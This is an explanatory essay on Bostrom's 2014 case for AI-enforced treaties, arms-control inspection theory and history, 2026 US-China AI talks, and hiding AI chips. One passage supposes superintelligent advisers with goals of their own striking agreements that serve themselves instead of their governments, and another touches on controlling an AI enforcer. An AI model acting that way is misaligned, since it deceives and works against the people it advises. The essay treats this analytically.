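# AI-enforced treaties and inspection in Bostrom's Superintelligence (2014)

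## What did the 2014 book suggest about treaties enforced with AI?

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* is a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, about what may happen once machines become superintelligent, which he defined as greatly exceeding human performance in almost every domain of interest. Much of the book concerns a world in which one such system gets far ahead of everything else, but Chapter 11 considers a world in which several powers hold advanced machine intelligence and none of them dominates. At the end of the chapter (pp. 180–184), Bostrom asked whether those powers could unite by treaty. He thought that even a world that starts out divided could come under a single authority "almost immediately" (p. 184), through a negotiated agreement that settles its main coordination problems. Advanced AI might give rivals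 an easy way to check on each other and an enforcer that every side can trust, both of which they usually lack when they negotiate.

In Bostrom's argument, the transition is the period in which machine intelligence passes human level, and "post-transition" means after it. A multipolar outcome is a world with several powers, none of them dominant. A treaty might create a singleton, which is Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, whatever its form.

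### The idea of a singleton

Bostrom borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. In a mailing-list message archived under November 1998, he discussed a "singleton hypothesis" and stressed that it left open which goals a singleton would pursue. One possible goal, he wrote, was to let humans and their successors live as they pleased without coercion. He gave a fuller account in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a short note that a philosophy journal printed in 2006. There he described a top-level agency that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

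Many arrangements would count as a singleton, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine so strong that nobody could thwart its plans. Bostrom also allowed for a singleton made only of norms, with no government. For example, a moral code might tell its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can monitor one another, those outside lose by staying out, so they join, and the code spreads to everyone. Bostrom counted such a code as a singleton if it is detailed enough to steer the behaviour of world society as a whole. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within its reach.

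A singleton does not have to run people's lives. Bostrom compared it to a liberal democracy, which contains many people with conflicting aims, and he imagined a machine that stays out of sight and only guarantees security or a few other background conditions. All these forms of singleton can solve global coordination problems. A treaty would therefore create a singleton if every power signed it, it covered the matters most vital to them, and no signatory could break it, even if each kept its own flag and laws.

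Bostrom wrote that a singleton, a world with one authority, could be good, bad or neutral. His main worry was that nothing outside a bad one could correct it. A state that ruins its own economy today gets overtaken by competitors, loses people to emigration and picks up ideas and technology from better-run neighbours, but a singleton would have no neighbours. Surveillance and other security technology might also make its authority permanent. He also warned that trying to create a singleton by force, against opponents with real power, could be costly and dangerous, which is one attraction of the treaty route.

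Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would end up as a singleton. His evidence was the long growth in the size of political units, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. The 2014 book appeals to the same trend (p. 176). This evidence is fairly thin, because the last step, from many sovereign states to one authority, has never happened. The two most ambitious attempts he cited, the League of Nations and the United Nations, each followed a world war and created only limited world government.

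### Three routes after the transition

*Superintelligence* describes three ways a multipolar world could later become a singleton, and the treaty is the last of them. One is a second technological leap, which could give a single power a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate the world (p. 177). Another depends on organisations whose members are wholly loyal to a common goal, which would avoid the internal conflicts that keep firms and states from growing larger. An example is a clan of identical emulations, where an emulation is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to act as that person would (pp. 178–180).

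In Bostrom's example of a second leap, two projects reach superintelligence only a few days apart. If research then runs thousands or millions of times faster than human research, the next breakthrough may take days, hours or even minutes, and a lead of a few days could be decisive. Retaliation would be a weak deterrent because digital minds can keep backups. A counterstrike that killed nine-tenths of the aggressor's population would mean little if the dead could be restored at once (pp. 177–178). Powers in that position have a reason to want a binding agreement early, though the one that expects to make the breakthrough first has a reason to stall. Bostrom added that if rivals could also steal or copy technology that much faster, the leader would lose its advantage.

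To explain how an organisation could be made reliably loyal, the book draws on a paper by Carl Shulman, who described examining one saved emulation through exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of its software. Its owners could then run copies whose loyalties they already knew, and the copies could agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time, before experience changed their values. Shulman wrote, in a passage Bostrom quotes on page 180, that a state could use such copies to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to build a permanent totalitarian regime. Bostrom calls methods for shaping an artificial agent's goals "motivation selection", and his solution to treaty enforcement relies on them.

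### What the powers stand to gain

The treaty argument starts with a list of benefits on page 180. The powers would avoid wars and arms races. They could settle space at the pace that is best for everyone, instead of rushing as competitors would. Bostrom's earlier paper *What is a Singleton?* cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts that, without a singleton, a colonisation race would burn up much of what there is to colonise. The powers could also develop further generations of AI without hurry, test new designs thoroughly, and postpone other technologies that might threaten humanity's survival.

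Uniform rules would also be possible. Bostrom mentioned protection against exploitation and abuse for both biological and digital minds, including emulations, and a guaranteed standard of living. He noted that the guarantee would require some form of population control. As the chapter explains earlier (pp. 163–166), software can reproduce far faster than people can, so if every new mind has a claim on a common pool of resources, numbers may grow until each share is tiny. No country could easily fix this alone, since a neighbour with looser rules could go on copying digital minds.

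The last benefit on the list depends on what the powers want. Bostrom pointed out that agents whose preferences can be almost completely satisfied with limited resources would rather have a guaranteed slice of the future than fight for all of it and risk getting nothing. Suppose two equally strong powers can either fight, with the winner taking everything, or sign a treaty that gives each of them half. If a power values resources in proportion to their quantity, fighting and signing each have an expected value of 0.5, so its only reason to sign is to avoid the destruction of war. But if half the resources would give a power 95% of what it could ever want, signing is worth 0.95 to it and fighting only 0.5. Such a power would accept an equal split even if it had a 90% chance of winning, because fighting would then be worth 0.9.

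The case for a treaty is strong among powers that can be satisfied and much weaker among powers that always want more. An AI system built to maximise some quantity without limit would belong to the second group. A treaty would still let it avoid the losses of a war, which might be large, but it would have no special reason to prefer a certain outcome to a gamble.

### Three obstacles

Overfishing and military budgets show that parties can fail to reach a deal even when the gains would be large. Bostrom asked what stands in the way, starting with monitoring. Parties often cannot find out whether the others are complying without spending more than they are willing to (pp. 180–181). Better inspection technology should help, but cheats would also have new technology, and designing a weapon or a new AI system inside a computer may leave hardly any physical trace. The tool Bostrom discussed at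 most length was reliable lie detection, for use on the officials responsible for keeping the treaty.

Detecting a violation is sometimes enough to enforce a treaty, because the injured party can then withdraw, which the violator wants to avoid. This fails when cheating brings such an advantage that the violator no longer cares what anyone else does. For those cases, Bostrom proposed an independent agency strong enough to overrule any signatory, with all the parties jointly overseeing its design (p. 182).

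Bostrom expected bargaining to outlast the other two obstacles. Parties who would all gain from an agreement can still fail to reach one because they cannot settle how to divide the gains. AI might change such negotiations, since some machines may be able to commit irrevocably to a demand and prove to others that they have done so (pp. 182–183). Bostrom hoped that the parties would converge on some norm of fairness, but he did not claim to know that they would.

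### How confident was Bostrom?

The book suggested less about treaties enforced with AI than the words "almost immediately" imply. On page 181, Bostrom wrote that it was "not entirely clear" whether monitoring would become cheaper on balance after the transition. Three pages later, he listed monitoring and enforcement among the costs that "perhaps" "might plummet". The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, but the second is more optimistic. Between them, Bostrom had introduced lie detection, "if it could be developed", and a trustworthy enforcer, which would require highly effective motivation selection. He did not return to the encrypted, invisible weapons programme of page 181 to explain how inspectors would find it. A reader who doubts that either invention will arrive is left with the more cautious view on page 181.

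Bostrom's claim about speed concerns only how long successful talks would take. He argued that hard bargaining would affect the terms of an agreement, but he saw no clear reason why it should cause long delay "if an agreement were ever to be reached" (p. 184). He gave no probability that the talks would succeed. For minds that think thousands of times faster than people do, even a very long negotiation might take little calendar time.

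Bostrom also described what could happen without an agreement. There might be fighting, and one side might win and build a singleton around its own coalition. Or the conflict might never end, in which case no singleton would form and everyone would do far worse than they could have. His forecast of an eventual singleton is therefore more likely to hold than his forecast of a treaty, because conquest would also lead to a singleton.

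### Who the parties are

The passage is set after the transition, when decision-makers are either superintelligent themselves or have a superintelligence to advise them (p. 177). An enforcement agency able to overrule great powers would have to be an extremely capable AI, so its builders would face the control problem, which is how to make sure that such a system does what they intend. Bostrom acknowledged this difficulty, the hardest for his argument, but replied that superintelligent builders would have far better odds of solving it than humans have now (p. 182).

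The reply is reasonable, but it moves part of the difficulty to an earlier stage, because a government that negotiates on a superintelligence's advice must already be able to trust that adviser. If the advisers have goals of their own, they may well make an agreement that gives them, rather than the governments, the gains Bostrom describes (p. 180). His hope for a fair division depends on the same condition, since he expected a shared human preference for fairness to help only if people succeed in passing their values on to the machines (p. 183).

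Bostrom did not offer the treaty as a way around that problem. Chapter 11 ends by warning that a multipolar world leaves unsolved the original problem of getting an agent to serve the people it is supposed to serve, and that coordination failures between the powers may make matters worse (p. 184). The next chapter returns to how to give a single AI system acceptable values. The treaty pages are therefore part of a case against relying on a balance of power for safety. Bostrom did not write them as advice to present-day governments, since they have no superintelligence to consult.

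### Early readers

The passage seems to have attracted little notice of its own when the book was new. The researcher Katja Grace led a weekly discussion of the book on the web forum LessWrong and opened the session on this part of chapter 11 on 20 January 2015. It drew 35 comments, according to LessWrong's *Reading Group* index, compared with 233 for the first session the previous September. Most of that drop is probably because the group was shrinking anyway, as the sessions just before and after drew 52 and 21.

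Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely admiring review for the journal *Futures*, did not discuss the treaty argument. His criticism about cooperation was of a later chapter, which dealt with a stage before any such treaty. There, Bostrom called for AI projects to collaborate but did not suggest how companies in a competitive market could be brought to invest in one another. Brundage also reported at length the dispute over whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought it could not, because he saw intelligence as a collection of many separate skills, with no single place to improve it. If Hanson was right, a world of several powers is more likely, and the book should have spent more than five pages on whether they could agree on a treaty.

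## Why do rivals who would both gain from a treaty fail to agree on one?

Bostrom used nuclear disarmament to illustrate the problem (pp. 180–181). Two nuclear rivals might both be better off without their bombs, and their leaders might even agree in principle to scrap them, but each fears that the other will cheat. They therefore need verification, a way to check that both sides are keeping the agreement. Inspectors would have to watch the stockpiles being destroyed. They would then have to keep monitoring reactors and other facilities, and collect intelligence from instruments and informants, to make sure that nobody was rebuilding the weapons.

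Bostrom listed three costs of inspection that can keep rivals from agreeing. Somebody must pay the inspectors. The inspectors may be spies who leave with commercial or military secrets. And each side may still fear that the other has a hidden stockpile, since inspecting one site cannot rule out a bomb at another. He thought this fear was perhaps the most significant cost.

Bostrom spent one sentence on why states are reluctant to admit inspectors, and the only reason he gave was fear of spying. Arms-control researchers have explained this reluctance more fully. The information that proves a state's honesty may also help its rival attack it.

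### How good does inspection have to be?

Suppose two states have signed a treaty. While both keep it, each receives a payoff of 3, which stands for the money it saves and the safety it gains. A state that cheats without discovery gets 5. If the treaty collapses, or if the other side catches the cheating in time to respond, the payoff is 1. Write p for the chance that the other side catches a cheat in time. Cheating is then worth, on average,

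5 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 5 − 4p.

Complying is worth 3, so cheating is no better as long as p is at least 50%. That standard is fairly undemanding, because inspectors could miss almost half of all violations and cheating would still be worse on average.

Now suppose that undetected cheating is worth 50, because it brings a decisive strategic advantage. Cheating is then worth 50 − 49p, and complying is at least as good only if p is at least 47/49, or about 96%. If undetected cheating were worth 500, p would have to be at least about 99.6%. A treaty on a weapon that could bring such an advantage therefore needs almost perfect inspection, and the inspectors must also be quick. If a decisive breakthrough can come within hours, as Bostrom thought possible, a report the next morning would come too late.

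The example assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent state. If they did so one time in ten, and the treaty collapsed each time, complying would be worth only 2.8, and the 50% threshold would rise to 55%. The example also assumes that somebody acts when inspectors find a violation. A state has less to fear from being caught if it expects the other side to hesitate. In an occasional paper, the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP, 2026) argued that Washington typically hesitates to call out violations and keeps observing an agreement long after its opponents have stopped.

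A state must also pay for inspection, which exposes some of its secrets. Let c be the amount it pays and s the value of those secrets. Signing then brings 3 − c − s and staying out brings 1, so signing is worthwhile only if c + s is at most 2. If c + s is higher than that, even two governments that sincerely want to disarm would refuse the treaty.

### Openness can help an attacker

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, began by observing that fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals who agreed to limit their arms could keep part of that money. A state that wants others to believe it is complying can let them inspect it. Coe and Vaynman judged the budget for monitoring to be typically negligible next to the cost of arming or war. In the example above, c is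 small and the obstacle is s.

Inspection reveals more than compliance. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base and what else the army keeps there. Coe and Vaynman called this the transparency–security trade-off and built a model of it with two states. State B can arm in secret. State A watches B and can respond with war, sanctions or arms of its own. If A relies only on its own spies and satellites, a treaty can hold when

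δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here λ is the chance that B's secret programme succeeds within one period, τ is the chance that A detects a programme that has not yet succeeded, and k is what the programme costs B. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, V is what B gets if A punishes it, and δ slightly discounts the next period. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the largest reward A can threaten to withdraw, multiplied by the chance that A will have cause to withdraw it, because A detects the programme or because the programme succeeds and B's new strength becomes obvious.

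When A's own spies cannot see enough to check B's compliance, B has to let in A's inspectors. But the more A sees, the better it would do in a war against B. Beyond some level of openness, A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the treaty. B's openness therefore has a minimum, which depends on the temptation to cheat, and a maximum, which depends on the danger of attack. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no treaty is possible, even if B has no intention of cheating, because A cannot promise to forget what its inspectors saw.

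The payoffs in the earlier example show why this hurts the most important treaties first. Suppose that inspection costs 0.2 and that the value of the exposed secrets, s, is twice the detection rate, p. At a detection rate of 50%, the total cost is 1.2 and both states sign. At 96%, it is about 2.1 and both refuse. If a more discreet inspection method exposed only half as much, the cost at 96% would fall to about 1.2 and the treaty would be possible again.

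In the model, a treaty would always be possible if inspection gave A no military advantage, however strong B's temptation to cheat. Suppose B could build a decisive weapon quickly and A could respond only slowly. A faces that danger even without a treaty. With a treaty and perfect monitoring, A would learn of B's programme at once and respond just as slowly as before, so the treaty would leave A no worse off, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race in the meantime.

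The result assumes that full access would reveal everything, so whether inspectors find Bostrom's hidden stockpile depends on how much access a state allows. Coe and Vaynman defended this assumption by citing Iraq, where American-led investigators searched the whole country after the 2003 invasion and established at modest cost that it had no weapons of mass destruction. But Iraq was under military occupation at the time, which no government would accept as part of a treaty.

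The trade-off is harsher for some weapons than for others. The factories that make the explosive material for nuclear bombs are few and large, and they produce it slowly, so inspectors can monitor them without access to many other sites. Turning that material into a bomb is a small job that might happen on any of dozens of military bases, so enforcing a ban on it would require inspectors on all of them. Cyber weapons are an extreme case. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, pointed out that these weapons get almost all their value from secrecy, so a state that lists them for an inspector loses most of that value.

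### Iraq and the interwar years

Iraq is also Coe and Vaynman's starkest example of a treaty that failed for this reason. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States demanded intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's officials obstructed many of them, even though Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. But the United States was also trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

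Coe and Vaynman concluded that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. The evidence about Saddam's motives is strong, but the conclusion also assumes that Washington would have left him in power once satisfied about the weapons. Its efforts to overthrow him give reason to doubt this.

The treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the theory better. The great powers limited the number and size of their large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build and everyone could see it in the dockyard, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Conscripts could become soldiers quickly and civil aircraft factories could switch to bombers, so a reliable check would have needed inspectors inside the country.

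Britain refused to have inspectors because it wanted to hide its weakness. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while foreigners did not know. If inspectors had revealed the shortage, France would have had less reason to trust Britain's promise to defend it. The United States similarly worried about what Japan might learn of American defences in the Philippines.

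Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety rather than at random. The arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

Historians have offered other reasons why governments accept or refuse limits. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguished between negotiating for disarmament, stability and advantage, and found that policymakers have usually pursued several of these aims at once. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argued that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control as one way to prevent war and contain challenges to their joint dominance. Coe and Vaynman answered earlier work of this kind by saying that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through a treaty, but this holds only if its rival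 will sign an unequal one.

### What the superpowers refused and accepted

The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an attempt to prevent a nuclear arms race. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, with the right to send inspectors into any country. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying the bombs first, and it objected to wide-ranging inspection as interference in its internal affairs.

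The trade-off explains part of this refusal. The Soviet Union was a closed country, and inspectors looking for uranium would have seen much else. But the plan would also have taken away Moscow's veto and stopped the Soviet bomb project while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. Moscow might well have refused even if inspectors could have seen nothing but uranium. American officials had doubts about inspection too. A 1951 CIA report quoted by Coe and Vaynman said that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviets less room for concealment but increase the risk of sensitive American disclosures. It recommended limits on inspection.

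The Open Skies proposal is a cleaner test because it didn't require either side to give up weapons. In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them from the air. Soviet leaders rejected the idea as spying. They had more to lose, because much of what the flights would have revealed about the United States was already public, while the locations of Soviet bases were secret.

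Satellites later took many of the photographs without the other country's permission. In 1964, the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in their missile forces, because checking it would have needed inspections that neither side really wanted. By 1972, satellites could count missile silos and submarines, and the two governments signed the SALT I agreements, whose limits applied to things satellites could count. In 1992, the United States, Russia and other countries signed an Open Skies treaty that allowed observation flights with cameras of limited sharpness, though by then the flights revealed little that satellites had not already photographed.

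The negotiations over the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty are the best evidence for the theory, because the same two rivals first failed and then managed to agree on the same weapons. The treaty abolished American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, which satellites could not keep track of because they travelled on mobile launchers, often at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, fearing that inspectors would study the strengths and weaknesses of its other weapons. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to walk around factories that made stealth aircraft and radar. Some of them called the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because in theory it would have let the Soviets into a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA recommended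 no inspections at all.

In the second round, from 1985, the negotiators narrowed the inspections. The United States asked for access to a single missile factory, where the Soviets made a banned missile and a permitted one that looked much alike from outside. American engineers designed a scanner for the factory gate that could tell the two apart without showing how the permitted missile worked. Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. They thought revealing these would be embarrassing but would hardly change the balance of power.

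Both governments knew that the inspections would not catch everything. They could probably accept this because each still had thousands of other nuclear weapons, so hiding a few missiles would have gained either side very little. In terms of the numerical example, the treaty needed a detection rate closer to 50% than to 96%.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects far more of the world's nuclear activity, but mainly in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Those countries open their nuclear plants to the agency, while the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises choose which civilian sites to offer. Emery-Xu and colleagues noted that the IAEA's model applies largely to regional powers and that great powers have never accepted anything as invasive.

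Even regional powers resist inspections of their militaries. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted comprehensive monitoring of its reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where it had reportedly tested high explosives suitable for a nuclear bomb. Coe and Vaynman thought this made sense because easy access to those bases might have given the United States a list of targets. They argued that Iran could not safely sign a treaty with the perfect monitoring critics wanted, and that imperfect monitoring might be good enough.

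### Have great powers ever given up a weapon they could not replace?

Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The best-known cases fit this pattern. The United States already had a large nuclear arsenal when it renounced biological weapons in 1969. The naval powers limited battleships but kept spending on other weapons. The superpowers abolished their intermediate-range missiles but kept missiles on submarines. If advanced AI can bring a decisive advantage, the only substitute for it may be better AI, and a treaty limiting it would have no clear precedent.

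Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that states are most tempted to cheat on a treaty when the weapon it covers has no substitute. Such a treaty therefore needs the closest inspection, which exposes the most secrets. History does not show whether states refused these treaties because they could not do without the weapon or because they could not accept the inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals could agree to a treaty even on a decisive weapon if inspectors could check compliance without learning anything of military use.

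States have also accepted limits on weapons they would never abolish. The superpowers capped their long-range missile launchers in 1972, although nothing could have replaced their nuclear forces. Coe and Vaynman pointed out that a cap of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a ban, because one hidden bomb matters much less to a state that already faces a hundred. In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) wrote that verified treaties arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse.

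The reply shows that the record does not rule out an AI treaty, but it offers no example of success. It also depends on a way to inspect AI systems without exposing secrets, which nobody has yet shown to work for the most powerful systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues did not rule out a verified agreement. They thought it too soon to say whether such an agreement, a non-proliferation regime or a single international AI project would be the most feasible.

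### Where governments stood in late 2026

In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) recommended asking why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to make an agreement enforceable. At the end of 2026, the United States and China were still mostly facing the first question. They had begun to talk regularly about AI but had published no agreement that provided for verification.

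Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September but reached no formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans before the summit for an emergency line for AI incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House then announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

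US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue's aims in a November speech, summarised in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The two governments would try to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other of serious incidents. None of this requires one side to inspect the other. A warning line can work without verification because both sides want to avoid an accidental war.

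Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's side gave a vaguer version. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Trump also said they would create common safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's Polish report *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

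Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be very hard. To confirm that a person had approved an attack, an inspector would need to see how orders pass through a country's military command, which is among the last things a state would show a rival.

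Wider relations between the US and China were mixed. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Military contacts were growing, but by early December, days before the two presidents' fourth meeting, their armed forces had still not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

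On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary domestic arrangement (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor for each company. The auditors would provide some verification of what the companies do, but the accord is not a treaty and gives China no right to check anything.

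## Would AI make treaty violations easier to see or easier to hide?

Bostrom expected AI to do both, and he did not say which effect would be larger. He expected new inspection techniques but named only lie detection. He was more specific about concealment. Cameras would not detect digital minds designing a weapon inside a computer, and a violator could encrypt the work so heavily that investigators could not read it even if they seized the machines (p. 181).

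A nuclear weapons programme needs uranium, large factories and thousands of workers, any of whom might reveal it, while a design project run by digital minds needs chips, electricity and cooling. If inspectors cannot read the work, they can still look for the computers that run it, so the answer to Bostrom's question depends partly on how well anyone can hide hardware. Researchers have begun to estimate this.

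### Inspectors who forget what they saw

Bostrom left out the most ambitious inspection scheme connected with the book, which Carl Shulman proposed in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Shulman suggested using copies of a loyal emulation as treaty inspectors. His proposal comes in the paragraph right after the passage Bostrom quoted on page 180, which imagines a state with enough of these copies for one to watch each of the other residents.

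Suppose two states distrust each other, and each staffs its government with copies of one loyal emulation. They form joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. The teams run inside a program that protects them from tampering and whose code anyone can read. They observe and test everyone in both countries, and any member can raise the alarm without the others' consent. Their messages must be public and too short to hide codes. The states regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved version, erasing whatever they have learned since.

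Coe and Vaynman pointed out that a state cannot promise to forget what its inspectors saw. The resets address this problem because Shulman's inspectors really would forget, so a country could open its military bases to them with much less fear of helping an attacker. Some information could still get out, since even a bare alarm could carry a message if the inspectors had agreed in advance what its timing would mean.

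The scheme also needs emulations, which do not exist, and a host program that neither government can corrupt. Inspectors can only watch the residents they know about, so they would miss digital minds on a hidden computer. The scheme therefore does not by itself solve the problem on page 181.

### Getting more out of existing records

Inspectors could benefit from AI long before anyone builds an emulation. Governments and companies already hold far more satellite photographs, phone records, customs forms and electricity bills than people could study. If software can read them cheaply, an agency can examine all of them instead of a few that look suspicious. The software may also detect things that nobody had noticed, just as it can measure a person's pulse in ordinary video from faint changes in the colour of the face.

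This works on old records too. A building permit, a shipment of cooling equipment and a rise in electricity use may each look ordinary, but together they may reveal a data centre years after its owners thought they had hidden it. A government planning to cheat would have to worry that future software might detect the violation from records left today.

Searching everything also produces false alarms. Suppose a country has 5 million commercial buildings, ten of which contain secret data centres, and software that studies satellite images flags 99% of the secret sites but also 1% of the innocent buildings. Inspectors would get about 50,000 false alarms. If they then checked the flagged buildings' electricity records with the same accuracy, and the errors in the two checks were independent, only about 500 innocent buildings would remain on the list. Each secret site would still have a 98% chance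 of being on it, slightly above the 96% that a treaty on a decisive weapon needed in the earlier example.

A determined cheat would try to break that independence by choosing a building that looks ordinary on both tests, such as an old factory with its own generator. The cheat could also run the same detection software on its own site and change the site until the software no longer flagged it. AI therefore helps inspectors most against violators who are careless or who left traces before such tools existed.

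### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) returned to surveillance, mainly because he was worried about what individuals might do. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and settling conflicts between states.

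In one of Bostrom's examples, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials such as glass, metal and batteries. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000 attackers. The police would have to stop each of them in advance.

To show what this might take, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a human officer reviews the video and can question the wearer or send the police. He calculated that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of its economic output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year.

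Bostrom also wrote in the article that the authorities would not have to break encryption, because they could watch what people type and what appears on their screens. This would work against human cheats but not against the digital minds on page 181, which need neither keyboards nor screens; at best, the cameras might catch the people who installed the computers.

Bostrom thought such a system might make arms-reduction agreements easier to verify, but found it equally plausible that stronger control at home would make conflict between states worse. He noted that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Another difficulty is that the tags report to the wearer's own government, which may be the one breaking the treaty. Its rivals would learn nothing unless they could see the video too, and video from every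 ministry and barracks would reveal far more than the inspections the superpowers refused during the Cold War.

Most of the criticism has been about the surveillance itself. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, called the hypothesis the most dramatic sign yet that an uncritical embrace of security thinking may lead to surveillance of the whole planet. Bostrom had said that he was leaving most of the drawbacks aside and was not judging whether such surveillance would be good overall. He described his article fairly, but it therefore cannot settle whether anyone should build the system.

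Robin Hanson objected in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with bombs, germs or computer hacking. He also warned against basing policy on unlikely extremes. His point about data counts against the claim that the danger is already growing, but Hanson acknowledged that Bostrom's article did not make that claim. Past data would also give little warning of a single new invention.

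In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković feared that expanded surveillance could radicalise some people into wanting to destroy civilisation. He named this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens. He also suggested mapping dangerous technologies before anyone develops them, which would be more useful to treaty negotiators because they must know what to ban before inspectors can look for it.

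### How easy is it to hide AI chips?

AI chips that a party has not declared to inspectors are the closest thing today to Bostrom's invisible weapons programme. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divided the enforcement of an AI agreement into three sub-problems in *How to Catch a GPU*. Inspectors must prevent monitored chips from doing forbidden work, ensure that all newly made chips go to monitored sites, and find existing undeclared chips.

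Koopmanschap and Barten thought governments could solve the problem of new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the chips' finest features. In the worst case, governments could stop production altogether. If governments tracked new chips successfully, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began, because the hidden stock could not grow afterwards.

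To judge how large that stock might be, Koopmanschap and Barten used figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI had located facilities holding about 3 million, or 15%. It had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but knowing the owner does not always tell an inspector where the chips are. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expected that further work would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred secret sites with 10,000 chips each.

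The 15% figure makes detection look harder than it is, because Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large facilities. Governments also have spies and their own satellites, and can require companies to disclose their records.

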